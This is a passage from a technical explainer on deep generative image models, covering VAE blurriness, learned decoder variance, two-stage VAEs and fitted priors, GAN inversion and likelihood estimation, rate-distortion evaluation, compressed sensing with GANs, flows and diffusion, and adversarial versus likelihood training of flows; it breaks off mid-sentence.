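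Many researchers fix γ at 1, which reduces the distortion to half the squared error plus a constant. One extra bit of information in the latent then adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the loss through the rate term. The bit lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error, summed over all pixels, by more than 1.39.

A fine detail, such as the exact position of a hair, might make certain pixels black (0) in half of the images and white (1) in the other half. If the latent doesn't encode the position, the decoder minimises its expected squared error by making those pixels mid-grey, with an error of 0.25 each. Encoding the position reduces the error by at most 0.25 per pixel, so the detail has to affect at least six pixels to justify using one bit. The model averages out smaller details, so the image looks blurred.

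Dai and Wipf (2019), in *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models*, name the fixed variance as a likely contributor to blurry samples and recommend learning the variance γ together with the networks. Asperti and Trentin showed that the best γ is the mean squared error per pixel value, because setting the derivative of MSE/(2γ) + ½ ln γ to zero gives γ = MSE. They therefore calculated γ from the current error during training. On CIFAR-10 the error ended at 0.0041. At that variance, a bit has to reduce the squared error by only 0.006 to be useful, so even a detail that affects a single pixel can be worth encoding.

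Dai and Wipf found that a learned variance gave the best reconstruction FID on all four of their datasets but did not always improve the samples. Over ten runs, the average sample FID improved from 160.5 to 76.7 on CIFAR-10 but worsened from 52.0 to 54.5 on MNIST and from 55.9 to 60.5 on CelebA. The samples were sharper than with the fixed variance but had many artefacts.

### The right images with the wrong probabilities

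Dai and Wipf's explanation starts from the fact that photographs of faces occupy only a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values. As an idealisation, suppose they lie on a smooth surface, or manifold, of r dimensions inside the d-dimensional pixel space, with r much smaller than d. A VAE has to find the manifold and learn how often images occur in each part of it.

Reconstructing images well and sampling them well are separate problems. For example, a dataset might consist of photographs of a disc that slides along a wire, so that a single number, the disc's position, determines the whole image. If the disc is near the left end in 90 percent of the photographs, a VAE could reconstruct every position exactly and still place the disc near the left end in only half of its samples.

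Dai and Wipf proved that if the data fill the whole space (r = d), a sufficiently flexible VAE that reaches the best possible objective has learned the right distribution, even though its encoder and decoder are Gaussian. If the data lie on a lower-dimensional manifold (r < d), the objective has no lower limit. As the decoder variance γ shrinks towards zero, the density on the manifold grows without bound, much as it does for a model that puts narrow spikes on whole-number pixel values. In this limit, reconstructions are perfect and the decoder has learned the manifold, but different distributions on the manifold can reach the same optimum.

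The size of the terms explains which problem training works on. Near the optimum, the distortion behaves like (d/2) ln γ. The encoder has to locate each image more precisely as γ shrinks, which adds −(r/2) ln γ to the rate. The objective is therefore approximately

((d − r)/2) · ln γ + terms that stay bounded

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and Dai and Wipf used 64 latent coordinates. Even if the model needed all 64, halving γ would improve the objective by about 1,040 nats. Even a mismatch of a few dozen nats in the distribution of the latents is small by comparison, so training does little to correct it while the reconstructions can still improve.

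Dai and Wipf conclude that Gaussian encoders and decoders need not be the root cause of bad VAE samples. However, their proofs allow the networks to be arbitrarily complex, and the form of the encoder can matter when the models are restricted. In *Characterizing and Avoiding Problematic Global Optima of Variational Autoencoders*, Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2020) constructed a two-dimensional linear model whose true posteriors have correlated coordinates, and paired it with an encoder that could produce only posteriors with uncorrelated coordinates. The parameters that generated the data gave a loss of 0.532, while a wrong set gave 0.196 because the encoder could approximate its posteriors more closely. The model with the wrong parameters failed to reproduce the data distribution, and its aggregated posterior did not match the prior. A better optimiser would not have prevented this, because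 these parameters were the optimum of the loss.

### A second VAE for the latents

Dai and Wipf's remedy is to learn the distribution of the latents separately:

1. Train a VAE with a learned variance on the images.
2. Encode every training image and draw a latent from the encoder's distribution.
3. Train a second, much smaller VAE on these latents as if they were the data.
4. To generate an image, draw from a standard Gaussian, turn the result into a latent with the second decoder, and turn that latent into an image with the first.

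The second VAE avoids the first one's problem because its data, the first VAE's latent codes, fill their whole space. The first encoder uses some latent coordinates to describe the image and fills the rest with noise of variance 1, which its decoder learns to ignore. For the second VAE, r therefore equals d, and the term with ln γ disappears. Dai and Wipf also tried training both stages together, but this did no better than a single VAE. They attribute this to the extra parameters being used to reduce the reconstruction term. Latent diffusion later used the same two-stage design, with a diffusion model in place of the second VAE.

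The table gives their average sample FIDs. The second stage doesn't change the reconstructions, so any difference between the last two rows comes from the distribution of the latents.

| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, variance fixed | 52.0 | 84.6 | 160.5 | 55.9 |
| VAE, variance learned | 54.5 | 60.0 | 76.7 | 60.5 |
| Two-stage VAE | 12.6 | 29.3 | 72.9 | 44.4 |

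Dai and Wipf also used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of points through their pairwise similarities, to measure the distance between the latents and a standard Gaussian. The second stage reduced this distance from 2.85 to 0.43 on MNIST and from 7.42 to 0.29 on CelebA.

CIFAR-10 improved least, although its discrepancy fell from 1.08 to 0.00. Asperti and Trentin repeated the experiment and also reported the FID of reconstructions. It was 54.1, compared with 76.8 for first-stage samples and 73.1 for second-stage samples, so the second VAE closed only about a sixth of the gap between samples and reconstructions. Either the discrepancy measure misses differences that affect the images, or the decoder is very sensitive to small errors in the latents.

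In Asperti and Trentin's training runs on CIFAR-10, reconstructions and samples improved together between epochs 50 and 700, with the reconstruction FID falling from 120.9 to 53.8 and the second-stage sample FID from 143.8 to 69.8. However, doubling the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0002 lowered the mean squared error from 0.0041 to 0.0039 and raised the second-stage sample FID from 68.8 to 74.5. The higher rate left fewer latent coordinates unused, and Asperti and Trentin argue that a latent space with too many active coordinates is harder to control.

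On CelebA, training one model for longer lowered the squared error from 0.0056 to 0.0043 but raised the first-stage sample FID from 56.9 to 63.8. This is weaker evidence of a conflict, because the reconstruction FID also rose, from 45.8 to 48.1. Asperti and Trentin partly blame a resizing method that left jagged edges in the training images. They later corrected the resizing, increased the weight on the rate and reached a second-stage FID of 42.7. The second-stage latents still had a variance of about 0.85 instead of 1, and rescaling them lowered the FID to 38.6.

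### Autoencoders without a prior

If a separate model learns the distribution of the latents, the first stage may not need a prior. Ghosh and colleagues removed the encoder's noise and the rate from the VAE, which leaves an ordinary autoencoder. To keep the latent space smooth, their regularized autoencoder (RAE) penalises large latents and limits how sharply the decoder's output can change, for example by penalising large weights (RAE-L2) or rescaling each weight matrix (RAE-SN). After training, they fitted either a single Gaussian or a mixture of ten Gaussians to the latents and sampled from it.

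Ghosh and colleagues compared these models with a VAE and a Wasserstein autoencoder (WAE). A WAE directly penalises the mismatch between the aggregated posterior and the prior, but does not penalise the information that the latents carry about the input. For the VAE and WAE, the single Gaussian in the table is the standard Gaussian prior. For the other models, it is a Gaussian fitted to the latents.

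| Dataset and model | Reconstruction FID | Sample FID, single Gaussian | Sample FID, ten Gaussians |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VAE | 57.94 | 106.37 | 103.78 |
| CIFAR-10, WAE | 35.97 | 117.44 | 93.53 |
| CIFAR-10, plain autoencoder | 30.52 | 84.74 | 76.47 |
| CIFAR-10, RAE-L2 | 32.24 | 80.80 | 74.16 |
| CelebA, VAE | 39.12 | 48.12 | 45.52 |
| CelebA, WAE | 34.81 | 53.67 | 42.73 |
| CelebA, plain autoencoder | 40.79 | 127.85 | 45.10 |
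| CelebA, RAE-SN | 36.01 | 44.74 | 40.95 |

The plain autoencoder on CelebA is the clearest case of a good decoder with badly chosen latents. With the decoder unchanged, drawing latents from a mixture of ten Gaussians instead of a single Gaussian lowered the sample FID from 127.85 to 45.10, close to its reconstruction FID of 40.79.

On both datasets, the WAE reconstructs better than the VAE but produces worse samples when latents are drawn from the standard prior. When latents are drawn from ten fitted Gaussians instead, the WAE produces better samples than the VAE. The same reversal occurs on MNIST, so which model produces better samples depends on where the latents come from.

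Dai and Wipf found that a Wasserstein autoencoder (WAE) can produce poor samples when it has more latent coordinates than the data need. Its encoder adds no noise, so the latents of simple images lie on a lower-dimensional surface inside the latent space and can't match a Gaussian that fills the whole space. With 64 coordinates on MNIST, their WAE had a sample FID of 115.0.

A model's samples can have a lower (better) FID than its reconstructions. On MNIST, the WAE with ten Gaussians scored 9.39 for samples and 10.03 for reconstructions. But on CIFAR-10, a large gap remained for every model. Ghosh and colleagues report that using up to 100 Gaussians improved results only marginally.

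Their results for the two-stage VAE are much worse than Dai and Wipf's, with a sample FID of 109.77 on CIFAR-10 instead of 72.9. They used a different network and trained it for at most 100 epochs. Asperti and Trentin, who confirmed the lower figure, trained the first stage for 1,000. The comparison therefore does not show which method is better.

*Batch norm with entropic regularization turns deterministic autoencoders into generative models* (2020) proposes a method designed to give Gaussian latents, but reports that even this method benefits from fitting a mixture afterwards. The paper explains that the penalty on the latents competes with the reconstruction loss, so perfectly Gaussian latents are not always feasible.

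A fitted prior can also be too flexible. The prior with the lowest rate on the training images is their aggregated posterior, a mixture of one narrow Gaussian per image. Decoding samples from it would give reconstructions of the training images instead of new images.

### An energy-based prior

Dutta, Amballa and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs*, fit a more flexible prior to a VAE that has finished training. Their method, EVaLP, multiplies the original Gaussian p₀(z) by a learned factor:

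p(z) = e^(−f(z)) · p₀(z) / Z

The energy function f is a network whose output should be low where the encoder's latents are common and high in the holes. Z is the constant that makes the total probability 1, and computing it exactly would require integrating over the whole latent space. Dutta and colleagues avoid this integral by training a normalizing flow to produce latents that follow p(z). They alternate between updating the flow and updating f, and show that this amounts to training a type of GAN on latents instead of images if the steepness of f is limited. The method can produce better samples, using more computation, by drawing 500 candidates from the flow and using f to choose among them.

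The encoder and decoder stay fixed, so the reconstructions do not change. The sample FIDs were as follows.

| Prior | MNIST | CelebA | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 19.34 | 48.73 | 108.6 |
| Flow alone | 15.05 | 39.90 | 84.21 |
| EVaLP | 9.21 | 38.96 | 77.17 |
| EVaLP with 500 candidates | 8.10 | 35.90 | 76.43 |

On CIFAR-10, the best FID is still slightly worse than the 74.16 of the RAE-L2 with ten Gaussians. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the VAE's decoder, which a new prior cannot improve. The gain was also small for NVAE, a much larger VAE with many groups of latents. EVaLP replaced the prior of only the topmost group and lowered the FID on CIFAR-10 from 47.10 to 42.70. An earlier energy-based method, NCP-VAE, reached 24.08 by modelling all the groups, but it needs far more computation for each sample.

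Dutta and colleagues also trained several VAEs with different weights on the rate and fitted new priors to each. At a very high weight, the aggregated posterior nearly matched the standard Gaussian, and the holes almost disappeared. The standard Gaussian, NCP and EVaLP gave similarly poor FIDs because the VAE had not learned to reconstruct well. At low weights, EVaLP was clearly better than the other two. The best weight therefore depends on the prior. With a fixed Gaussian, a low weight produces holes that ruin the samples, but a prior fitted to the encoder's latents recovers much of the lost sample quality and lets the samples benefit from the better decoder.

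## GANs that make convincing images but cannot reproduce a given one

A GAN has the opposite weakness to a VAE with holes in its latent space. Its generator trains only on latents drawn from the prior, so its samples can be convincing. But nothing in training requires any latent to reproduce a particular photograph. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers measured how badly GANs of the time failed at this and investigated why.

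### Searching for a latent

Without an encoder, reproducing an image x means finding the latent z that minimises

‖G(z) − x‖²

where G is the generator. This is known as GAN inversion. The basic method is gradient descent, which starts from a random latent and repeatedly changes it in the direction that reduces the error.

The search can fail because it gets stuck at a latent that is not the best one, or because no good latent exists. The second happens when the image lies outside the generator's range, the set of all images it can produce. *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models* (Bora, Jalal and colleagues, 2017) used an early GAN design called DCGAN that turned 100 random numbers into a face of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 values. That generator's range has at most 100 dimensions in a space of 12,288, so a real photograph will almost never lie exactly in it.

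Bora and colleagues tried to tell the two kinds of failure apart. When the target was an image generated by the GAN itself, the search recovered it almost perfectly. When the target was a real face from CelebA, the closest image it found had a mean squared error of 0.020 with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, or a PSNR of about 23 dB. Assuming that the search works as well for real faces as for generated ones, they concluded that most of the error came from the GAN's limited range.

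Larger generators are harder to invert. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) found that gradient descent on the latent failed to invert a 15-layer Progressive GAN, even when the target was one of the GAN's own images.

### What the generators left out

To find out which things a GAN leaves out, Bau and colleagues ran a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to one of 336 object classes, on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images and compared the area each class covered. They summarised the differences by putting these areas into the FID formula in place of the Inception features. On photographs of bedrooms, the distance was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN, compared with 5.57 between two random sets of real bedrooms. WGAN-GP produced too few beds, curtains and cushions. StyleGAN got those about right but still produced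 too few doors, wardrobes and people.

They then looked at individual photographs. Since they could not reliably invert a whole generator, they inverted only its later layers. Given the right intermediate features, the later layers can produce every image that the full generator can, so if they cannot produce a photograph, the full generator cannot either. They first trained a network to guess the latent, then adjusted the intermediate features until the output matched the photograph as closely as possible, with a penalty for moving far from features that the early layers would produce.

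The search recovered the pixels of generated images almost perfectly. A large error on a photograph therefore probably reflects a limit of the generator, although the search may also work less well on photographs.

A Progressive GAN trained on photographs of churches produced fewer people, cars and fences than the real photographs contain. Its reconstructions left out large human figures entirely rather than distorting or blurring them. A GAN trained on bedrooms reconstructed a dining table with a white tablecloth as something like a bed with a white sheet.

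A GAN can leave out a difficult object with little loss of visual quality, because a church with nobody in front of it still looks like a real photograph. This may explain the omissions, but Bau and colleagues did not determine the cause. They noted that the church GAN omitted people even though people are more common in the training images than some objects it did generate, such as fountains.

Reconstruction and sample variety can also improve together. *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs* (2020) measured the LPIPS error of reconstructions of 50,000 training images and found that an ordinary GAN reconstructed most of them poorly throughout training. The paper's GAN, which also receives a class label as input, reconstructed the images better and produced more varied samples.

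### Estimating a GAN's likelihood

A GAN's generator adds no noise to its output, so all of its probability lies on its range. A photograph outside the range has a density of zero. Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, obtained a finite likelihood by assuming that every generated pixel carries Gaussian noise with a fixed variance σ²:

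p(x) = average over z from the prior of N(x; G(z), σ²I)

Parzen window estimation approximates this average with randomly drawn latents, but hardly any of them produce an image close to x. Suppose that, to produce such an image, each of 50 latent coordinates must fall within a range about a tenth of the prior's width. Then only about one draw in 10⁵⁰ is useful, so a million draws will almost certainly include none.

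Wu and colleagues used annealed importance sampling (AIS) instead, which moves gradually from the prior towards the latents that could have produced x:

1. Draw a latent from the prior and give it a weight of 1.
2. Raise a number t from 0 to 1 in many small steps. At each value of t, the target distribution is proportional to p(z) · p(x|z)^t, so it starts as the prior and ends as the true posterior.
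3. Whenever t rises by a small amount δ, multiply the weight by p(x|z)^δ.
4. Move the latent at random in a way that suits the new target distribution.
5. Repeat with several independent latents. The average of their final weights estimates p(x).

The estimates used 16 latents and 10,000 steps per image. The logarithm of each estimate is too low on average, but *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs* (2024) explains that this lower bound tightens with more steps. For an image generated by the model, the correct latent is known, and running the procedure backwards from it gives an upper bound. The two bounds differed by about 10 nats for the larger GAN and by less than 2 nats for the other models. This check applies only to generated images, so the error on real digits could be larger.

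The table shows the results on MNIST in nats, where higher is better. Models with the same number of latent coordinates had the same decoder architecture.

| Model | Latent coordinates | AIS, test images | AIS, training images | Parzen window, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 50 | 991 | 1,299 | 351 |
| GAN | 50 | 627 | 648 | 300 |
| VAE | 10 | 705 | 791 | 409 |
| GAN | 10 | 329 | 347 | 260 |

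With 50 coordinates, the VAE's log-likelihood on test images is 364 nats higher than the GAN's, or about 0.67 bits per pixel. Parzen window estimation shrinks this gap to 51 nats and ranks the two VAEs in the wrong order. Judging the models by their samples is no more reliable, since Wu and colleagues could not see a difference in quality between the two GANs' samples, although the GANs' log-likelihoods are almost 300 nats apart.

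The GANs had not memorised the training digits, since their likelihoods for training and test images are close. The larger GAN produced the digits in the wrong proportions, with 37 images of a 1 and only one of a 2 among 100 samples. But producing a digit ten times too rarely lowers the log-likelihood of an image of that digit by at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, for the same reason that a small mixing weight lowers it so little.

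The latents at the end of an annealed importance sampling (AIS) run are approximate draws from the true posterior, so decoding them shows how well the model can reproduce a given image. The VAEs reproduced nearly every digit, but the GANs failed on some, including digits from their own training set, which suggests that they had missed whole styles of handwriting.

The assumed noise is the weakest part of the method. *Entropic GANs meet VAEs* (2018) argues that a Gaussian noise model may not be appropriate for high-dimensional data. Wu and colleagues tested how much the noise assumption mattered by replacing the fixed variance with an optimal one. The larger GAN gained 79 nats on validation images, a substantial improvement but far less than the 364-nat gap.

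### Rate–distortion curves for finished models

*Evaluating Lossy Compression Rates of Deep Generative Models* (Huang, Makhzani and colleagues, 2020) evaluates models with a rate–distortion curve instead of a single likelihood. Alemi and colleagues had trained a new VAE for each point on the rate–distortion plane, whereas Huang and colleagues took a trained model, kept its decoder and prior fixed, and looked for the lowest possible distortion at each rate. They defined distortion as the squared error between the image and the decoder's output, with no noise added, so VAEs and GANs can be compared directly.

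For each image x, they look for the distribution over latents that minimises

rate + λ · distortion

The best distribution over latents is proportional to p(z) · exp(−λ‖x − G(z)‖²). When λ is zero, this is the prior, so the rate is zero and the "reconstruction" is a random sample. As λ grows, the distribution concentrates on latents whose outputs are close to x, and the result approaches the best reconstruction the model can give. The curve therefore reflects the model's samples at low rates and its ability to reconstruct at high rates.

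These are the same distributions that AIS passes through under Gaussian noise, with λ equal to t/(2σ²), so one AIS run gives the whole curve with about as much computation as a single likelihood estimate. Like that estimate, the curve is biased in a known direction, and is too high on average. Training an encoder network to find the latents was much less accurate for GANs. It even ranked the GAN with 100 latent coordinates below the smaller ones, probably because separate groups of latents can produce similar images, and a Gaussian encoder can describe only one group.

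On MNIST, VAEs had lower distortion than GANs with the same decoder architecture at medium and high rates. This is unsurprising, since VAEs train on reconstruction and GANs do not. Huang and colleagues compared codes of 2, 10 and 100 latent coordinates. A larger code reduced distortion at high rates for both kinds of model, but increased it at low rates only for VAEs.

They attribute the VAE's loss at low rates to holes in the latent space, which take up more of the prior as the code grows. The holes could also help explain why VAE samples are blurry. A small code avoids them but cannot hold fine detail, so a designer must choose between unrecognisable samples and blurred ones.

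An adversarial autoencoder trains on reconstruction, like a VAE, but uses a discriminator to push the aggregated posterior towards the prior. At high rates, its curve was better than the GAN's and slightly worse than the VAE's. At low rates, it matched the GAN's and was slightly better than the VAE's.

Making a GAN's decoder deeper reduced distortion at medium and high rates but made no difference at low rates. On CIFAR-10, four kinds of GAN with the same code size had nearly identical rate-distortion curves, so code size mattered more than the training method. The main patterns on MNIST also held when distortion was measured on neural network features instead of pixels.

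### Two ways of damaging a VAE

To test whether the curve could distinguish between faults, Huang and colleagues took a trained VAE with 10 latent coordinates and damaged it in two ways.

They first degraded its prior with the 0.01/0.99 mixture of Theis and colleagues, so that nearly all latents came from a much wider Gaussian, with a variance of 10 in each coordinate. Most samples were garbage, but the likelihood fell by at most 4.6 nats. The high-rate end of the curve hardly changed, while distortion at low rates rose sharply. At a high rate, the encoder can use 4.6 nats to keep the latents within the good part of the prior, which it cannot do at a rate of zero.

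The second kind of damage, blurring the decoder's output, raised distortion at high rates because the decoder could no longer produce a sharp image. It lowered distortion at low rates, so the blurred model appeared to have better samples than the original.

That improvement is a flaw of the measure. At a rate of zero, the sample s is independent of the image x, and the average squared error is

total variance of the data + total variance of the samples + squared distance between their means

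A perfect model has the same mean and variance as the data, so its distortion is twice the data's variance. A model that always outputs the grey average image has half that distortion. Blurring the samples improves the score because it makes them vary less.

Under this formula, a GAN that omits some kinds of image may score better at a rate of zero, because its samples may be less varied. Good results at low rates are therefore evidence that a GAN rarely produces garbage, but not that it covers the data. The omissions show up at high rates, because the generator cannot get close to the missing images at any rate.

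### Recovering images from few measurements

The limited range of a GAN has practical consequences in compressed sensing, the recovery of an image from fewer measurements than it has pixel values. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the pixels, as in some medical scanners. With the weights in a matrix A, the measurements are

y = Ax + noise

Many images fit the same measurements, so recovering the original requires an assumption about what images look like. The classical method, Lasso, assumes that the image is a combination of a few simple patterns. Bora and colleagues instead assumed that the image lies near the range of a generator G. They searched for the latent z that minimises ‖AG(z) − y‖² plus a small penalty on large latents, where A is the measurement matrix and y is the vector of measurements.

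They proved that with enough random measurements, the distance between the recovered image and the true one is, with high probability, at most

6 · (distance from the true image to the closest one in the range) + 3 · (size of the noise) + a term for an imperfect search

For common network designs, the number of measurements needed grows in proportion to the number of latent coordinates and layers, but only with the logarithm of the image size. The method can therefore work with very few measurements. However, taking more measurements does not shrink the first term.

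Both effects appeared in the experiments. On MNIST, where the generator was the decoder of a VAE with 20 latent coordinates, the method was as accurate with 25 measurements as Lasso was with 400. Its error stopped falling after about 100 measurements, and Lasso became more accurate somewhere above 500. On CelebA, the DCGAN produced reasonable faces from 500 measurements, with a squared error of 0.028, or about 21.5 dB. Using all 12,288 pixel values, about 25 times as many measurements, raised the decibel figure to only 23. Lasso was better above 5,000 measurements.

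Tirer and Giryes reported similar figures in *On the Convergence Rate of Projected Gradient Descent* (2020), using a DCGAN and half as many measurements as pixel values. Two versions of the search reached 23.56 and 24.00 dB on one face.

A normalizing flow does not have this limit, because every image has a latent. *Invertible generative models for inverse problems* (Asim, Daniels and colleagues, 2019) trained a flow called Glow on CelebA and ran the same kind of search, starting from a latent of all zeros, the most probable point of the prior. Glow gave higher PSNRs than a DCGAN, a Progressive GAN and Lasso over a wide range of measurement counts, while the GANs soon stopped improving. Glow also removed noise better than the DCGAN and beat BM3D, a strong classical method, by almost 2 dB.

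The difference was clearest in faces unlike most in CelebA, whose subjects are mainly young and light-skinned, without beards or glasses. The DCGAN removed one man's glasses and beard and the Progressive GAN failed to reproduce darker skin, while Glow kept these features.

A model that can produce every image, including pure noise, can still help to choose between them because, as Asim and colleagues explain, some directions in the latent space change the image much more than others. Starting from zero, the search mainly uses the directions with large effects, and each new measurement lets it use roughly one more. They proved a version of this for linear flows, showing that if the effects of successive directions shrink quickly enough, the expected error becomes small as the number of measurements approaches the number of pixel values. The drawback was computing time, at about 11 minutes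 for one image of 128 by 128 pixels.

*Instance-Optimal Compressed Sensing via Posterior Sampling* (2021) cites two further studies in which invertible models outperformed models with small latents. Another solution is to adjust the GAN's weights as well as the latent for each image, as *Image-Adaptive GAN based Reconstruction* (2019) does. In Asim and colleagues' version of this method, the DCGAN had about 3.6 million adjustable parameters for an image of 12,288 values, so it could fit almost anything. Glow still had higher PSNRs on CelebA faces.

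### Inversion and recovery in 2025 and 2026

GAN inversion has improved since these experiments, mainly by giving the search more numbers to adjust. StyleGAN first converts its random input into a second latent, w, which controls every layer. In the extended space W+, each layer can have its own w. *Advancing Facial Stylization through Semantic Preservation Constraint and Pseudo-Paired Supervision* (2025) describes W+ as more expressive but harder to edit. It also notes that searching for a latent is still precise but computationally intensive, while encoders trained for the purpose are faster but less precise. *Learning Common and Salient Generative Factors Between Two Image Datasets* (2025) compared encoders for several StyleGAN spaces. The W+ encoders were best at swapping attributes such as glasses between faces, but reconstructed the faces slightly less well.

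Diffusion models can now reproduce most of the detail in an arbitrary photograph. In a latent diffusion model, inversion encodes the photograph with the autoencoder and then runs the denoising ODE backwards to find the starting noise. The simplest method, DDIM inversion, is inexact because each backward step needs the network's output at a point it has not yet reached. It uses the output at the current point instead, and the errors accumulate. *Latent Bias Alignment for High-Fidelity Diffusion Inversion in Real-World Image Reconstruction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) corrects each backward step until the matching forward step returns to the point where the backward step began. It also adjusts the autoencoder's latent to make the decoded image more accurate.

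The table gives their PSNRs in dB for 5,000 everyday photographs and three versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

| Generator | Image width in pixels | DDIM inversion | Autoencoder alone | Best version of the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 512 | 14.10 | 26.75 | 28.14 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 768 | 14.80 | 30.09 | 30.72 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 1,024 | 16.04 | 32.28 | 32.52 |

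Chen and colleagues treat the autoencoder's reconstruction as the upper bound for inversion. Their method exceeds this bound because it adjusts the latent that the encoder produced. Without that adjustment, it reached a PSNR of 26.65 dB on the oldest model, just below the bound. The main limit on reconstruction is now the autoencoder, no longer the generator's range. PSNR alone would have been a poor target for adjusting the latent. Minimising only the pixel error raised PSNR to 29.16 dB, but smoothed away textures and increased the LPIPS error from 0.055 to 0.106.

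Diffusion models have also become common for recovering images from incomplete measurements. *Regularized Training of Intermediate Layers for Generative Models for Inverse Problems* (2022) points out that they can in principle produce any image, so their range is not strictly limited as a GAN's is. The difficulty is drawing samples that also fit the measurements. Ahmed and Makin (2025), in *Solving Diffusion Inverse Problems with Restart Posterior Sampling*, repeatedly restart part of the sampling process to reduce accumulated errors, and report better reconstructions than earlier diffusion methods. However, *Diffusion Models are Provably Efficient Priors for Sparse Recovery* (2026) cites proofs that, under standard computational hardness assumptions, sampling images that fit a set of linear measurements can be intractable even when ordinary sampling is easy. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tested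 methods for this kind of sampling on scientific problems and found persistent gaps between the range of solutions they produced and the correct range.

*A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems* (Denker, Hertrich and Neumayer, 2026) compares generative methods with simpler ones on simulated X-ray scans of walnuts. With scans from only 16 angles, LSR, a small network trained to remove noise, reached 29.60 dB. The best diffusion method, DiffPIR, reached 27.71 dB, and PnP-Flow, which uses a closely related kind of model, reached 27.56 dB. With 32 angles, PnP-Flow was 0.6 dB behind LSR but had a better LPIPS score (0.027 against 0.042). DMPlug, the method most like that of Bora and colleagues, searches for the starting noise of a diffusion model. It stayed between 19.5 and 19.8 dB whether it had 16 angles or 128, and its images did not fit the measurements, so the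 search itself probably caused the low scores.

The bias towards familiar images also remains. When Denker and colleagues trained the models on human organs, artificial ellipses or celebrity faces and then tested them on walnuts, PnP-Flow and two of the diffusion methods did worse than total variation, a classical method that needs no training. Where measurements were missing, LSR tended to leave a blur, while the diffusion methods filled in realistic structures that were not in the walnut. Denker and colleagues consider the invented structures more harmful in medicine and science, because a blur is easy to recognise as a failed reconstruction.

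## One invertible network trained for likelihood and for realism

VAEs and GANs differ in both architecture and training, and either difference could explain a gap in their scores. A normalizing flow avoids this problem because it generates images from random latents, as a GAN does, and also has an exact likelihood. Researchers can therefore train the same network for likelihood or for realism and compare the results.

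### Why a flow reconstructs every image

Let f be the flow's invertible function from images to latents, and p₀ the density of the prior. The change-of-variables formula gives the density of an image x:

p(x) = p₀( f(x) ) · | det( ∂f/∂x ) |

The Jacobian matrix ∂f/∂x contains the rate at which each latent number changes with each pixel value. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f scales a small volume around x. If an image had only one pixel and f doubled distances near x, an interval of width 0.01 around x would become one of width 0.02. Both intervals must hold the same probability, so the density at x would be twice the density at f(x).

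Likelihood training maximises the logarithm of this product. With a Gaussian prior, the p₀ term is highest for latents close to zero. The flow could increase this term by squeezing all images into almost the same latent, but the determinant term penalises that.

*Density estimation using Real NVP* (2016) introduced the flow that most of the early experiments used. Each of its steps leaves some values unchanged and uses them to compute a shift m and a scale s for the others. With only two values, a step is

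z₁ = x₁, z₂ = ( x₂ − m(x₁) ) / s(x₁)

To undo the step, the flow computes the same m and s from z₁, which equals x₁, and then sets x₂ = m + s · z₂. Suppose an untrained network gives m = 5 and s = 2 when x₁ = 3. The input (3, 9) becomes (3, 2), and the reverse step returns 5 + 2 · 2 = 9. It would return 9 for any shift and any nonzero scale. The determinant for this step is 1/s, which is easy to compute.

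Because a flow is invertible, it reconstructs every photograph even before training, when its samples are still noise. Its reconstruction error therefore doesn't measure sample quality. The flow can recover a photograph from its latent even if the prior almost never produces that latent.

### Three ways to train the same flow

Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2017), in *Flow-GAN*, trained one flow architecture for likelihood, then adversarially, then for both. For adversarial training they used a Wasserstein GAN, in which a critic network learns to give real images higher values than generated ones, and the generator learns to close the gap. The hybrid minimises

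adversarial loss − λ · average of log p(x) over the training images

with λ = 1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 flow was a Real NVP. The MNIST flow was its simpler predecessor NICE, whose steps shift values without scaling them, apart from one scaling layer at the end. For MNIST, the sample score is the MODE score, a variant of the Inception Score that also penalises a mix of digits unlike that of the training set.

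| Training | CIFAR-10, IS | CIFAR-10, bits per dimension | MNIST, MODE score | MNIST, log-likelihood in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 2.92 | 3.54 | 7.42 | 3,334.56 |
| Adversarial | 5.76 | 8.53 | 9.24 | 1,604.09 |
| Hybrid | 3.90 | 4.21 | 9.37 | 3,342.95 |

The MNIST log-likelihoods are positive because they are log densities for pixel values scaled between 0 and 1. On the usual scale, they correspond to about 1.86, 5.05 and 1.85 bits per pixel.

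On CIFAR-10, adversarial training nearly doubled the Inception Score but gave a worse likelihood than uniform noise, which scores 8 bits per dimension. The hybrid came in between on both measures. On MNIST, the hybrid beat the other two on both measures, so the trade-off is not universal. Grover and colleagues suggest that the adversarial loss helped the likelihood generalise to test images, and that the likelihood term stabilised the adversarial training.

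However, the table understates the trade-off, because each row combines the best likelihood and the best sample score from a training run, and these can come from different moments. For MNIST, Grover and colleagues also report the exact log-likelihood when each network had its best MODE score. It was 3,288 nats for likelihood training, 3,122 for the hybrid and −26,350 for adversarial training. At that point the hybrid made better digits than the likelihood-trained flow, but its likelihood was 166 nats lower, or about 0.3 bits per pixel. Its likelihood was still far better than that of the adversarial flow, which was at about 56 bits per pixel. The 8.53 for CIFAR-10 is also the adversarial flow's best likelihood, which may not come from the moment when its Inception Score was 5.76.

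### Why adversarial training ruins the likelihood

The likelihoods of training and validation images fell together during adversarial training, so memorisation cannot explain the collapse. Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found the same on 32 by 32 pixel CelebA faces in *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs* (2017). All 19,867 validation faces had a very low density, which rules out a few unusual faces as the cause. Replacing the Wasserstein loss with the original GAN's Jensen–Shannon loss did not help.

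The flow had squeezed its samples into an extremely thin region of pixel space. Suppose that in one direction the samples have a standard deviation of s, and a real photograph lies a distance d from their centre. That direction contributes

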